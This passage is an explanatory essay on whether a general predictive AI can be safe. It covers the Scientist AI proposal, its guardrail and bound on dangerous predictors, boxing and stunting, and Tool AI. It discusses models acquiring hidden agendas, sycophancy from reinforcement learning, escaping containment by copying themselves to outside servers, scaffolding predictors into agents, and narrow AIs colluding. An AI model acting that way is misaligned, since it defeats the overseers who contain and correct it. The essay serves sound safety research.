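# Can a General Predictive AI Be Safe? Missing Abilities and Narrow Domains

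## What a general predictive system is, and what "safe only because" means

A general predictive system, or predictor, is an AI that gives probabilities on any subject, for whether a statement is true or for what comes next in a text. A user might ask one how likely a vaccine is to pass its final trial, or give it the first half of a contract and get back a likely second half. Safety researchers are interested in predictors because many of the worst scenarios for advanced AI involve a machine that acts in pursuit of some goal, making plans, resisting correction and gathering power. A machine that only answers questions, which is called an oracle in older work, looks less dangerous. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes the hope that a system that forecasts without pursuing goals of its own could be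 safer and still useful for many purposes.

Researchers disagree about whether that hope is justified and, if so, why. A predictor might be safe because it lacks something it would need to do harm, such as goals or the ability to plan. It might be safe only while it works on one narrow subject, or only if people ask it the right questions. Comparing these answers requires first explaining what training a predictor involves, how a predictor differs from the assistants and agents that companies sell, and what it means for a system to be safe for only one reason.

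### Prediction as a training task

Training requires a way to score answers. Probabilities are harder to score than plain answers, because a single rainy day does not show whether a 70% forecast of rain was right. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the solution to meteorology, where Brier set out in 1950 to find a penalty that forecasters could not lower by misreporting their beliefs. They call a scoring rule strictly proper if the expected penalty is lowest only when the forecast matches the true probabilities.

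Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's score each day is the probability it gave to whatever happened. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, an honest report scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. The forecaster can raise its average to 0.7 by exaggerating and reporting that rain is certain.

The logarithmic score removes the advantage. Its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If the true chance of rain is *q* and the report is *p*, the expected penalty (or loss) is

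−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

If the true chance of rain is 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611. Reporting 0.9 instead lowers the loss on rainy days from 0.357 to 0.105 but raises it on dry days from 1.204 to 2.303, so the expected loss rises to 0.765. A report that is too cautious also does worse. Reporting 0.5, for example, has an expected loss of 0.693. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives *p* = *q*, so the honest report has the lowest expected loss whatever the true chance is. The remaining 0.611 comes from uncertainty in the weather, which no forecaster with the same information could remove.

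The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence especially heavily. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, the score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In the rain example, a report of 0.99 has an expected loss of 1.389, more than twice that of the honest report.

Developers train language models on the same rule. They show the model a stretch of text, the model gives a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that follows. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this loss is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed. They also stress that the honesty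 result assumes the report does not affect the event, whereas a published forecast of a bank run, for instance, may help cause one.

A good score also depends on what the model is predicting. A language model is scored on how well it matches what people write, which often differs from what is true. If a text opens like a horoscope, the best prediction is more horoscope, even if the claims in it are false. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the process that collects and filters training text to a camera pointed at the world, and the model predicts what the camera will show. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that instead gives probabilities to true-or-false statements about the world itself. Both designs are general predictive systems, but a text predictor has to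 become good at imitating people, who write with purposes. Much of the later argument depends on this.

### Predictor, fine-tuned model and agent

Goal-directedness means preferring some states of the world to others and selecting outputs accordingly. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a pretrained language model, after only the training just described, is not goal-directed as a predictor of its training text. They compare two classifiers. One is trained with the plain logarithmic score, so its reports follow from its observations. The other is trained with a score that counts one class double, and they argue that it has a preference. If rain gets double weight, the best report for a true chance of 0.7 moves from 0.7 to about 0.82. The people who set the weights introduced this bias, but it is still some way from wanting rain, and the classifier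 does nothing to bring rain about. The example is better at showing how a training rule can bias reports than at illustrating a small agent.

Companies rarely sell a pretrained model without fine-tuning it. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, people or programs score them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Bengio and colleagues argue that this creates pressure toward outputs that steer the world, because the reward depends on an output's effect on an evaluator. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, where several of them work, gives the example of sycophancy, in which a model trained to please users tends to tell them what they like to hear.

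Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether a fine-tuned model is still a predictor. They think "predictor of the world" is a plausible description of a pretrained language model, but they list others, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that picks from a repertoire of human authors, and an agent that seeks accuracy over the long run. Low loss on the training text doesn't show which description is right, because each kind of model could produce the same outputs on that text. Hubinger and colleagues are more doubtful that "predictor" is the best description of a model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

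A developer can also build an agent (a system that chooses its outputs for the outcomes they bring about) without changing the model, by adding scaffolding, which is ordinary software that feeds the model inputs and acts on its outputs. For example, a program could give a text predictor a work log that opens with a goal, cutting a company's computing bill, and then lists the steps an expert engineer has taken so far. The predictor supplies the likeliest next step, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the log and queries the predictor again. Each call to the model is a prediction about an engineer, but the loop as a whole pursues the goal. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that humans are agents, so sampling text from a model of human writing, in a context that sets a goal, often yields agentic behaviour by imitation. Bengio and colleagues distinguish predicting what agents do,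 which is all the model does in this example, from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence events.

The strongest models of late 2026 are much more than pure predictors. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a model that combines pretraining with reinforcement learning and operates computers and browsers. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the model's November successor as OpenAI's model for the hardest projects. Findings about such models are about fine-tuned models and agents, and they apply to a pure predictor only where some argument connects the two.

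### Three ways to restrict a system

How much a system can do to the world depends partly on its affordances, the actions and channels open to it. Fornasiere and colleagues give as examples a scale that can only display weights, a chess robot that can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access that can send emails, query databases and run code. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish reducing a system's affordances from other restrictions, such as narrowing its knowledge to one field or limiting how far ahead it can plan.

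Three terms help distinguish the options. Capability restriction means making or keeping a system unable to do something, whatever anyone asks of it. Domain confinement means limiting what a system learns, answers or does to one subject or task. Containment means isolating a running system so that it affects the world only through approved channels.

A model that predicts the shapes of proteins receives a sequence of amino acids and returns a three-dimensional structure. This domain confinement also results in a capability restriction. The model cannot write a fraudulent email, because it never learned any language. Nobody needs to contain it to prevent that, even if anyone with a copy can run it on a networked computer. But the confinement does not remove any of the model's abilities within biology.

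A general text predictor with no tools is not confined to a narrow domain, because its training covered computer security along with cookery and law. It lacks an affordance, the ability to run programs, but a few lines of scaffolding would supply it. Even without that scaffolding, it may well be able to write a program that breaks into a bank, which a reader can copy and run.

The last case is a general model, perhaps even an agent, on a computer whose only connection is a screen that approved staff read. None of its skills or subjects have been removed, so safety depends on the walls, the wiring and the staff. If the containment fails, a fully capable system gets out.

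Domain confinement is also ambiguous, because a limit on a system's task need not limit its knowledge. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the example of translation. Broad knowledge of the world improves translation, and developers already train translation systems on open-ended text, but users receive only translations. Drexler considers this compatible with safety even when the system's knowledge is superhuman. However, a translator that has learned some chemistry may reveal it if someone uses the model for another task, whereas a system that never learned chemistry lacks that knowledge in any use.

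The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew an early version of these distinctions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "capability control". John Danaher's summary of the chapter, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), explains the two most important terms. "Boxing" means containing the AI, either physically, with no robotic arms and perhaps a metal cage to block radio signals, or by restricting the information it can send out, at the extreme to a teletype that prints only "yes" or "no". "Stunting" means hampering the AI itself with slow hardware, little memory or limited data. Bostrom's example of limited data is an AI that may process only facts about peptide chemistry, which in present terms is domain confinement. Stunting therefore includes both weakening the system generally and narrowing its subject, which are worth separating.

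Bostrom thought that stunting a system too much would make it just another piece of dumb software, but that a system stunted too little could overcome its handicaps. Narrow data may help less than it seems to, because a powerful enough intelligence could infer a good deal about the rest of the world from facts that look purely chemical. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the same chapter, adds that boxing and stunting may only delay a superintelligence while somebody less careful builds an unrestricted one.

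### What "only because" adds

A system is "safe only because of X" if it would become dangerous were X removed and everything else left the same. A tiger in a zoo is safe for visitors only because of its fence, whereas a tortoise behind the same fence would be safe without it. The claim is counterfactual, so judging it requires knowing what the system would do without X. A record of safe operation can neither establish nor refute it, since both animals may have harmed nobody for years.

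Safeguards can also overlap. If a model knows no chemistry and runs on an isolated computer, either barrier alone might keep it from helping a poisoner. Then it would be wrong to say the system is safe only because of one of them, since it would stay safe without that one. If instead each barrier covers a gap in the other, the system is safe only because it has both, and losing either would make it unsafe. "It lacks some ability and it works in a narrow domain" could describe either arrangement, but the second calls for much more caution.

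Two commercial AI products come close to showing the counterfactual directly. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which the company says allow it to offer Fable to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos must apply through verification programmes. Anthropic thus judges the model fit for general release because of the safeguards, although the model still has the abilities they guard against.

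The word "only" matters because X can disappear, sometimes without anyone deciding to remove it. An inability argument is the case that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried or someone asked it to. That argument can fail as the system's abilities grow. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra in its High tier for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, fell below that level. OpenAI placed both models at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. An inability argument about AI research might therefore hold for Sol and fail for Astra. These ratings are for fine-tuned models, but a pure predictor's abilities can also grow with more training.

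New tools can remove X without any training, for example when someone gives the text predictor a browser and runs it in a loop. A change of use can also remove X. A protein model that a hospital uses to find medicines poses a different risk when someone uses it to look for a toxin, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

### Harm from aims, errors and misuse

Whether a system is safe also depends on which kind of harm is meant. Suppose a regulator asks a predictor how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, and it returns a probability that is far too low. It may have done so because the low figure leads to an outcome the system favours, in which case the harm comes from the system's own aims. Or it may have had too little data about livers, which is an honest error. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as honest even when it is wrong, provided that no preference about the consequences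 shaped its answer. Misuse can cause harm even when the prediction is accurate, for example if a poisoner asks the same question and gets a correct answer.

Most proposals deal with only part of this. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to misalignment that arises within the predictor, and exclude deliberate misuse and uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse a system that has no goals, and they would restrict access and filter questions. Containment can stop a system from acting on its own, but it does little about a mistaken answer that reaches a trusting person through the approved channel. Confining a system to one domain reduces misuse outside that domain but may not reduce misuse within it.

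There are four main positions on what could make a general predictor safe. Bengio and colleagues hold that it can be safe at any level of intelligence if its training never gives it goals, which is the idea behind their Scientist AI. Advocates of Tool AI and Bounded AI would instead keep systems to narrow domains, making them strong at particular tasks without making them general. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a predictor good enough to matter will also plan and have goals, so it is safe only while it is too weak to change much. Hubinger and colleagues think safety depends on how people query a general predictor, and would choose the context of each query so that the model predicts trustworthy humans rather than dangerous AIs.

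## Safe because it has no goals: the Scientist AI proposal

The Scientist AI proposal is the most ambitious of these positions because it sets no limit on how much a predictor may know. Bengio's keynote talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) starts from the premise that an AI will do serious harm only if it has both the capability and the intention. Evaluations can track capability, but Bengio expects it to keep growing, so he works on intention and asks whether a machine could understand the world thoroughly without having goals.

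Bengio's model for such a machine is the laws of physics. An accurate simulation of a bridge in a storm shows whether the bridge will stand or fall, and the equations contain no preference for either result. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, compares the predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. Forecasters have improved weather models for decades without making them any more likely to try to change the weather. If prediction in general works like this, then extending a predictor to chemistry, law and psychology should not give it goals either.

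People are a harder subject than storms because they have goals, which a good predictor must represent. But a system can predict an agent without being one, just as a detective can work out where a burglar will strike next without wanting to steal anything.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power should make a Scientist AI safer. Its training objective has a single best solution, which is the correct probabilities, and more computing power brings the network closer to it. An agent that maximizes reward may become less safe with more computing power, because only a capable system can carry out some harmful strategies, such as seizing control of the reward itself.

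### The three pillars of agency

The same paper divides agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances (ways to act on the world), goal-directedness, and intelligence (the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it). Bengio and colleagues claim that most kinds of loss of control require all three, so removing any one would prevent them. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, has no affordances, however intelligent they are. A brilliant system with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them one way rather than another. An agent with little intelligence, or with knowledge of only one narrow task, may be unable to carry out a dangerous plan.

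Two of these pillars, affordances and intelligence, are hard to remove from a useful general predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that its affordances cannot fall to zero, because people read its answers and act on them. Its intelligence is the reason for building it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the absence of goal-directedness, which is not an ability in the ordinary sense. A predictor without goals might still be able to assess a plan for a bank robbery perfectly well, but it would have no preference that the robbery take place.

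The claim has also become more cautious. In their 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues write only that removing a pillar substantially reduces the risk. The design limits affordances as well as goals, since the central component can only return probabilities.

### Other things a safe predictor might lack

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a "self-unaware" oracle, which would have a detailed model of the world but no concept of itself as part of that world. A system that doesn't represent the effects of its answers could not plan to manipulate someone through them. Users might ask the oracle how a person would most likely find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world with no advanced AI.

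Keeping a general predictor ignorant of itself may be difficult. A system that learns about computing, AI companies and current events has most of what it needs to infer that something like it exists and that people read its answers. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested leaving the AI out of the question where possible, and otherwise stipulating that its answer has no effect on the world. Their 2026 design depends much less on self-ignorance. The system decides which answers to withhold by using the predictor to forecast what would follow if they were released, and a predictor unaware of itself could not make those forecasts about its own answers.

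Memory between queries is easier to remove. In the 2025 plan, every query goes to a fresh instance, and identical queries get identical answers. An agent that pursues a goal for weeks must keep track of its goal and progress, and this system has nowhere to store them. But a user can restore the memory by pasting earlier answers into the next question. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a hidden agent might work out its situation from clues in the question.

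A predictor that could not model human minds would be poor at deceiving people, but also at much of what the Scientist AI is for. The Scientist AI explains a written claim partly by its author's intentions and has to forecast what people will do with an answer. Fornasiere and colleagues would keep the ability to model minds but restrict its use, so that members of the public could not ask how agents behave, for example what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

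### Separating claims from facts

The 2026 design begins with the training data. If the internet filled up with pages stating that the Earth is flat, a language model trained on them would be more likely to write the same. Bengio and colleagues would instead convert each text into a true statement, a step they call contextualization. By default, a text becomes a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time, which is true even if the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go into the data as facts.

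To explain a record that A said X, the predictor must then consider whether X is true, along with other possible causes such as A's motives. This lets it use testimony as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that X starts with a probability of 0.5, and a careful laboratory would report X with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. After one report, the probability of X is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. A report from an equally careful, independent laboratory raises it to 0.9. An advertiser who would assert X with probability 0.9 whether or not it was true leaves the probability unchanged. Likewise, many flat-Earth pages would mainly be evidence about the people who wrote them.

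The target of training is the Bayesian posterior. To calculate it, one starts with a broad set of possible explanations of the world, gives shorter ones more weight, and then reweights each by how well it accounts for the data. A prediction is the weighted average over all the explanations. If two equally weighted theories gave a drug a 2% and a 40% chance of damaging the liver, the answer would be 21%. A system that settled on the first theory would report 2%, which is dangerously overconfident.

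Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for general knowledge, so a neural network called the Predictor approximates it. For a hard question, a second component called the Explainer can propose intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor from random starting values rather than from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. They set out what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it.

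### Training without consequences

A predictor can learn to steer events if its training reward depends on how those events turn out. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who wants to forecast the team's result. He could predict a defeat and then play badly. An AI whose forecasts influence events might find similar shortcuts if its developers judged it by its accuracy after release.

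Consequence-invariant training is meant to close that route. Developers fix the dataset before training starts, and they may not reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor based on the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. This rules out both training on user approval and choosing the saved version whose forecasts did best after release. Developers can use later events only as ordinary records in the data for a new training run. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* uses the term "consequence-blind" for a similar aim and states that only one prediction is valid if an oracle ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing it.

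The rule against selecting for consequences applies to the company as well as to the algorithm. A firm that kept whichever version earned the most money would be doing that selection itself.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariant training mathematically. Rearranging the possible futures, in any way that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, gives each predictor a rearranged counterpart. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats the two alike. In one of their examples, a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and its chance of moving up equals the probability in the published forecast, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor could steer the counter to +10 by giving "up" a high probability when the counter is below +10 and a low one when it is above.

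Reflecting the number line swaps up and down. A predictor that is unchanged by this reflection must favour "down" at −5 exactly as strongly as it favours "up" at +5. If it pushes the counter toward 10 from +5, it must push it away from 10 at −5, so it cannot bring the counter to 10 from every starting point.

But steering toward zero looks the same after the reflection, so the symmetry permits it. The symmetries of the real situation limit the protection, and it is hard to tell how many an election or a company's computing budget has. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. They also apply the requirement to the training process rather than to every half-trained predictor, since a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

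### The guardrail

The Predictor may still have dangerous knowledge, so software around it controls which answers users see. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before showing the user this estimate, the software obtains forecasts of the chance of a designated harm with and without releasing the answer. The forecast with release is a 30% chance of harm, so the software withholds the answer.

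The 2026 paper measures the difference in log-odds, which for a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the system withholds its answer and 30% if it gives the answer. The log-odds then rise from −4.60 to −0.85, a difference of 3.75. The system withholds an answer when the rise reaches a chosen threshold, so it does not refuse a harmless question just because the world is already dangerous. This rule assumes that silence is the safe option, which may be false when a doctor urgently needs to know whether a patient can take a drug.

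People have to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, though they think an imperfect one is enough for a guardrail. The guardrail also relies on the same Predictor as the answer, so if the Predictor underestimates a harm, the guardrail lets the answer through. Their main theorem is about how likely training is to produce a Predictor that underestimates harm by enough to matter.

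### The bound on dangerous predictors

To apply the theorem, someone chooses a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server, and a limit on the extra risk. A predictor counts as dangerous if running it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than the limit, compared with withholding every answer. The probabilities come from the ideal posterior.

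Next, sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, so that those in a band are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's starting values are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply that fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

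The bound depends heavily on C_bad. For illustration, if R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. With the same R_shell, the bound is one in ten if C_bad is 100 million. If C_bad is a billion, the bound is 1, so it gives no information.

The proof is short and relies only on the fact that an average over the bands cannot exceed the figure for the worst band. Suppose that 70% of training runs have reached one band and 30% another, and that the dangerous fractions at the start were one in a billion and one in ten billion, respectively. If training multiplies neither fraction by more than 1,000, the overall probability is at most 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.3 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.73 in a million, which is below the worst band's limit of one in a million.

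The hard part is showing that R_shell and C_bad are small. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio compares this to the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. If severely harming a healthy user takes 100 crucial turns of conversation, the guardrail would have to pass 10,000 harmful replies for 100 such users to be harmed. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

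Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem does not assume independence, but the illustration does, and one shared fault could cause all 10,000 errors. A predictor that never learned to recognize gradual emotional dependence as harmful might pass all of those replies without anything resembling a plan. If one predictor in 10,000 in some band had that blind spot, R_shell would be at least one in 10,000, however many users were involved. Bengio and colleagues allow for something like this in their appendix, where they note that the estimate of rarity can collapse if the dangerous errors lie along directions in which a network can vary widely without changing its loss.

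The argument for a small C_bad depends on consequence-invariance. If training never responds to outcomes, it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could favour them only if danger happened to correlate with something that training does reward, such as accuracy or coherence. This is a good reason to expect a smaller C_bad than under reinforcement learning, but it does not establish how large C_bad is. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so it could still be very large.

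### Proofs, assumptions and tests

Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality, provided that C_bad exists, and they prove that the ideal posterior satisfies their symmetry definition. They also have a simpler result, which does not involve C_bad, that as the Predictor approaches the posterior, using it behind the guardrail becomes as safe as using the posterior there. This assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior, and that the posterior is safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment. The second condition could fail even if every answer passes the check, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

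They conjecture that R_shell is small but have not yet established this for any specific scenario. They also assume that nobody has slanted the data or the prior toward some outcome, and that the network learns the intended meaning of factual statements. They leave to later work the question of how several such predictors would behave together. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

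One of the paper's proposed tests is to train many networks from different random starts and search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would prove little, because a few thousand runs would probably miss dangerous networks if they were one in a billion. R_shell also covers levels of loss so low that a randomly initialized network would almost never reach them, so researchers cannot simply sample the bands that matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level.

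Another test would check whether quantities available to the training algorithm, such as gradients and the curvature of the loss, predict which networks in a band are dangerous. A strong link would suggest a large C_bad. Researchers could also test how the Predictor handles meaning by checking whether it answers paraphrases and translations consistently, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" in subjects where its data consist almost entirely of claims. With less compute, they could fine-tune an existing language model with the new objective and compare its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models.

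### Knowledge the model cannot put into words

A system's answers protect people only if they reflect what it has learned. A network trained on hospital records might represent a tumour's growth internally and still report what a doctor would have written, because the records contain doctors' notes, not the tumours themselves. Researchers call the problem of extracting this hidden information "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Bengio credits Paul Christiano and his collaborators with pointing out that developers can usually train a system to answer only about things for which they have examples.

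His reply relies on the Scientist AI describing unobserved causes in the same natural language that it uses for observed facts. If it has learned what "the tumour is growing" means from cases confirmed by scans, it should be able to apply the phrase to cases without scans. A user can then use the form reserved for facts to ask whether the tumour is growing, rather than asking what a doctor would say about it.

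Bengio accepts that this is not a full solution, because the system might have the answer and still return "unknown". He argues that safety requires only that, with enough data and computing power, people can trust the system whenever it is highly confident that a statement is true or false. If it is not confident that an action is safe, the guardrail blocks the action.

It is rarely certain whether a future harm will occur, so he would have the system judge statements about its probability, for example that the probability is between 0.90 and 0.95. Given the data and the prior, such a statement is either true or false, even though the harm itself is uncertain.

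This guarantee holds only in the limit, and it covers the questions people ordinarily ask. Bengio and colleagues note that after a finite amount of training, there may be rare questions on which the Predictor is overconfident. An attacker would look for those questions, and the safety argument does not cover adversarial queries. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, he pointed to the risk that the meaning of the unobserved variables will drift away from the words that describe them. He has arguments that this should not happen, but he could not completely rule it out.

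### An optimizer inside the network

A system could also acquire goals that are not part of its training objective. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning that it chooses its outputs for their results. Its reason is that consequentialist systems are more general than collections of heuristics. A commenter replies that the argument assumes an advanced agent locked in a box and ordered to predict, whereas developers fit a model to past observations and extrapolate from them.

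In 2025 Bengio and colleagues answered that a theory of the world with a hidden agenda built into it is longer, and therefore has a lower prior weight. Ten extra bits reduce that weight by a factor of 1,024. Planning a takeover would also use computing power that the network needs for prediction. This reply is more convincing about the ideal posterior than about the network that approximates it. The training algorithm does not try theories in order of length, and a compact general-purpose planner might be an efficient way to encode many separate predictions about people.

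The 2026 reply is that the origin of the errors doesn't matter. An optimizer inside the network would either show up in the Explainer's stated reasons or have to underestimate risk consistently across many questions, and the theorem already counts predictors that do that. This is correct, but counting such predictors does not make them rare. A single goal can cause thousands of coordinated errors, so multiplying the probabilities of errors as if they were independent gives little information about how common these predictors are. The reply works only if training also does little to favour such predictors, which is an empirical question.

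### Rating moves and choosing them

Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning to losing, with an ordinary classifier, which has no preference. Critics think this distinction is too sharp. A developer could train a network to rate chess moves, then connect it to a program that plays the highest-rated move. The combined system is a chess player, even though the network itself is unchanged.

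One reply is that a disinterested network differs from a system that is trying to win because its ratings don't depend on what people will do with them. Suppose a user announces that he will play the move with the lowest rating. The disinterested network gives the same ratings as before, because the quality of the moves has not changed. The system that is trying to win would reverse its ratings so that he would play the best move. The distinction is therefore real, even though the two systems could be indistinguishable in ordinary use.

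The distinction is a matter of degree, because training can involve more or less feedback from the world. A network that learns from records of other people's games gets no information about its own influence. One that learns from games in which its ratings decided the moves is closer to being an agent. A system rewarded for a company's share price over several years of its own decisions would be much closer still. The Scientist AI is at the safe end of this range, which is a reason to expect less agency but not proof that it has none. Even a rater with no stake in who wins offers no protection against a person who uses it to win.

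### Goals from outside

A user can turn a Scientist AI into an agent in much the same way. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn of a scaffolding loop like the one with the engineer's work log, which keeps asking what an agent would do to reach a goal. Limiting the Predictor to probabilities does little to prevent this. A program could list 1,000 plans for doubling a company's profits, ask how likely each is to succeed, and carry out the one with the highest probability. The 2026 paper also argues that the Predictor could reproduce ordinary next-word prediction if asked for the probability of each possible continuation of a text. A program could therefore use it to imitate a human expert step by step.

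Such a loop can also adopt harmful subgoals. If the plan most likely to succeed involves deceiving a regulator, an honest predictor will rate that plan highest. Improving the Predictor's accuracy also makes the resulting agent more capable.

The guardrail is the main technical answer, because it can assess each action before the program carries it out. Fornasiere and colleagues propose banning questions about agents. This would stop the most direct version of the loop but not the list of plans, where each question is only about whether one event would follow from another. The question about the toxin has the same form, so only the guardrail's estimate of harm could block it.

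Some of the safety benefit remains even in a loop. The goal and the rule for choosing actions are written in ordinary code that an auditor can read, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning may have goals that nobody chose and that are hard to find. Bengio and colleagues rely on this to answer the objection that a purely passive predictor would lose out to agents that can search, use tools and run experiments. They would put these activities in explicit, audited software around the Predictor. In the 2025 plan for scientific research, a separate generator proposes the experiments that would reduce uncertainty most, a guardrail screens them, and people carry them out. The most useful versions of the Scientist AI may therefore be agents that contain a disinterested component, and the theorem covers only that component.

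Safety then depends largely on who controls the surrounding code. Anyone with a copy of the Predictor could leave out the guardrail and write a simple loop in an afternoon. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone cannot prevent this, and also call for legislation, regulation and international treaties.

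## Safe because it works only in a narrow domain: Tool AI and Bounded AI

A short program can turn a Scientist AI into an agent, but an agent made the same way from a narrow system can do much less. Suppose a program uses a protein model to find the molecule most likely to bind to a tumour, sends that molecule to a laboratory, feeds back the result and repeats. This combination is a modest agent, but it can't mislead the laboratory's staff or copy itself to another server, because the model has learned nothing about staff or servers. Domain confinement relies on this lack of knowledge. Unlike the Scientist AI proposal, it doesn't depend on showing that training produced no goals, because a system trained only on proteins has few ways to pursue a goal.

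### Where three properties meet

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the most acute dangers come from AI that combines autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks humans are so effective because they combine all three, and that machines that did the same could replace them wholesale. He would keep AI from reaching high levels of all three together, and calls the AI that remains "Tool AI".

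The least worrying tools have only one of three properties: autonomy, generality or high capability. A bot that bids in auctions acts on its own, but it does one simple thing. A small language model can discuss almost anything, though not very well, and it responds only when prompted. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and does nothing else.

Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled but narrow, while a personal assistant of modest ability may be autonomous and general. An oracle can be general and highly capable while remaining passive. Aguirre counts all of these as tools but warns that managing them will take major effort. He adds that a tool need not be safe. In his comparison, a chainsaw and a pet tiger can both maim their owner, but only the tiger might do so on its own initiative.

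In this scheme, a general predictor is an oracle. It lacks only autonomy, so adding scaffolding can give it all three properties. A narrow predictor also lacks generality, so running it in a loop produces something closer to a self-driving car. That margin for error is probably the best argument for confining a predictor to a narrow domain.

Aguirre admits that the properties are hard to separate, because greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. He thinks it may be especially hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems with a deliberately weakened ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Narrow systems avoid this problem, but they may not stay narrow as developers improve them. For example, driving seems narrow, and fairly small systems can do it reasonably well, but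 Aguirre notes that making them reliable enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of the world.

Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from their account of agency, which has intelligence as one of its three pillars. A developer can limit an agent's intelligence by training it on data for a single task, or by distilling it from a general model, which means training a smaller system to reproduce what the larger one does on that task. The developer can then limit the agent's affordances to the same domain, so that it can only steer a car, for example, or only operate a drug-discovery robot. Bengio and colleagues think people might operate such agents safely if these limits make the risk of losing control small enough.

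They acknowledge that some risk remains and warn that narrow AIs could collude. An agent that knows chemistry, one that writes persuasive messages and one that breaks into computers could together do what none could do alone. Limiting each agent therefore doesn't limit the group unless something also restricts how the agents communicate.

### Testing a narrow system

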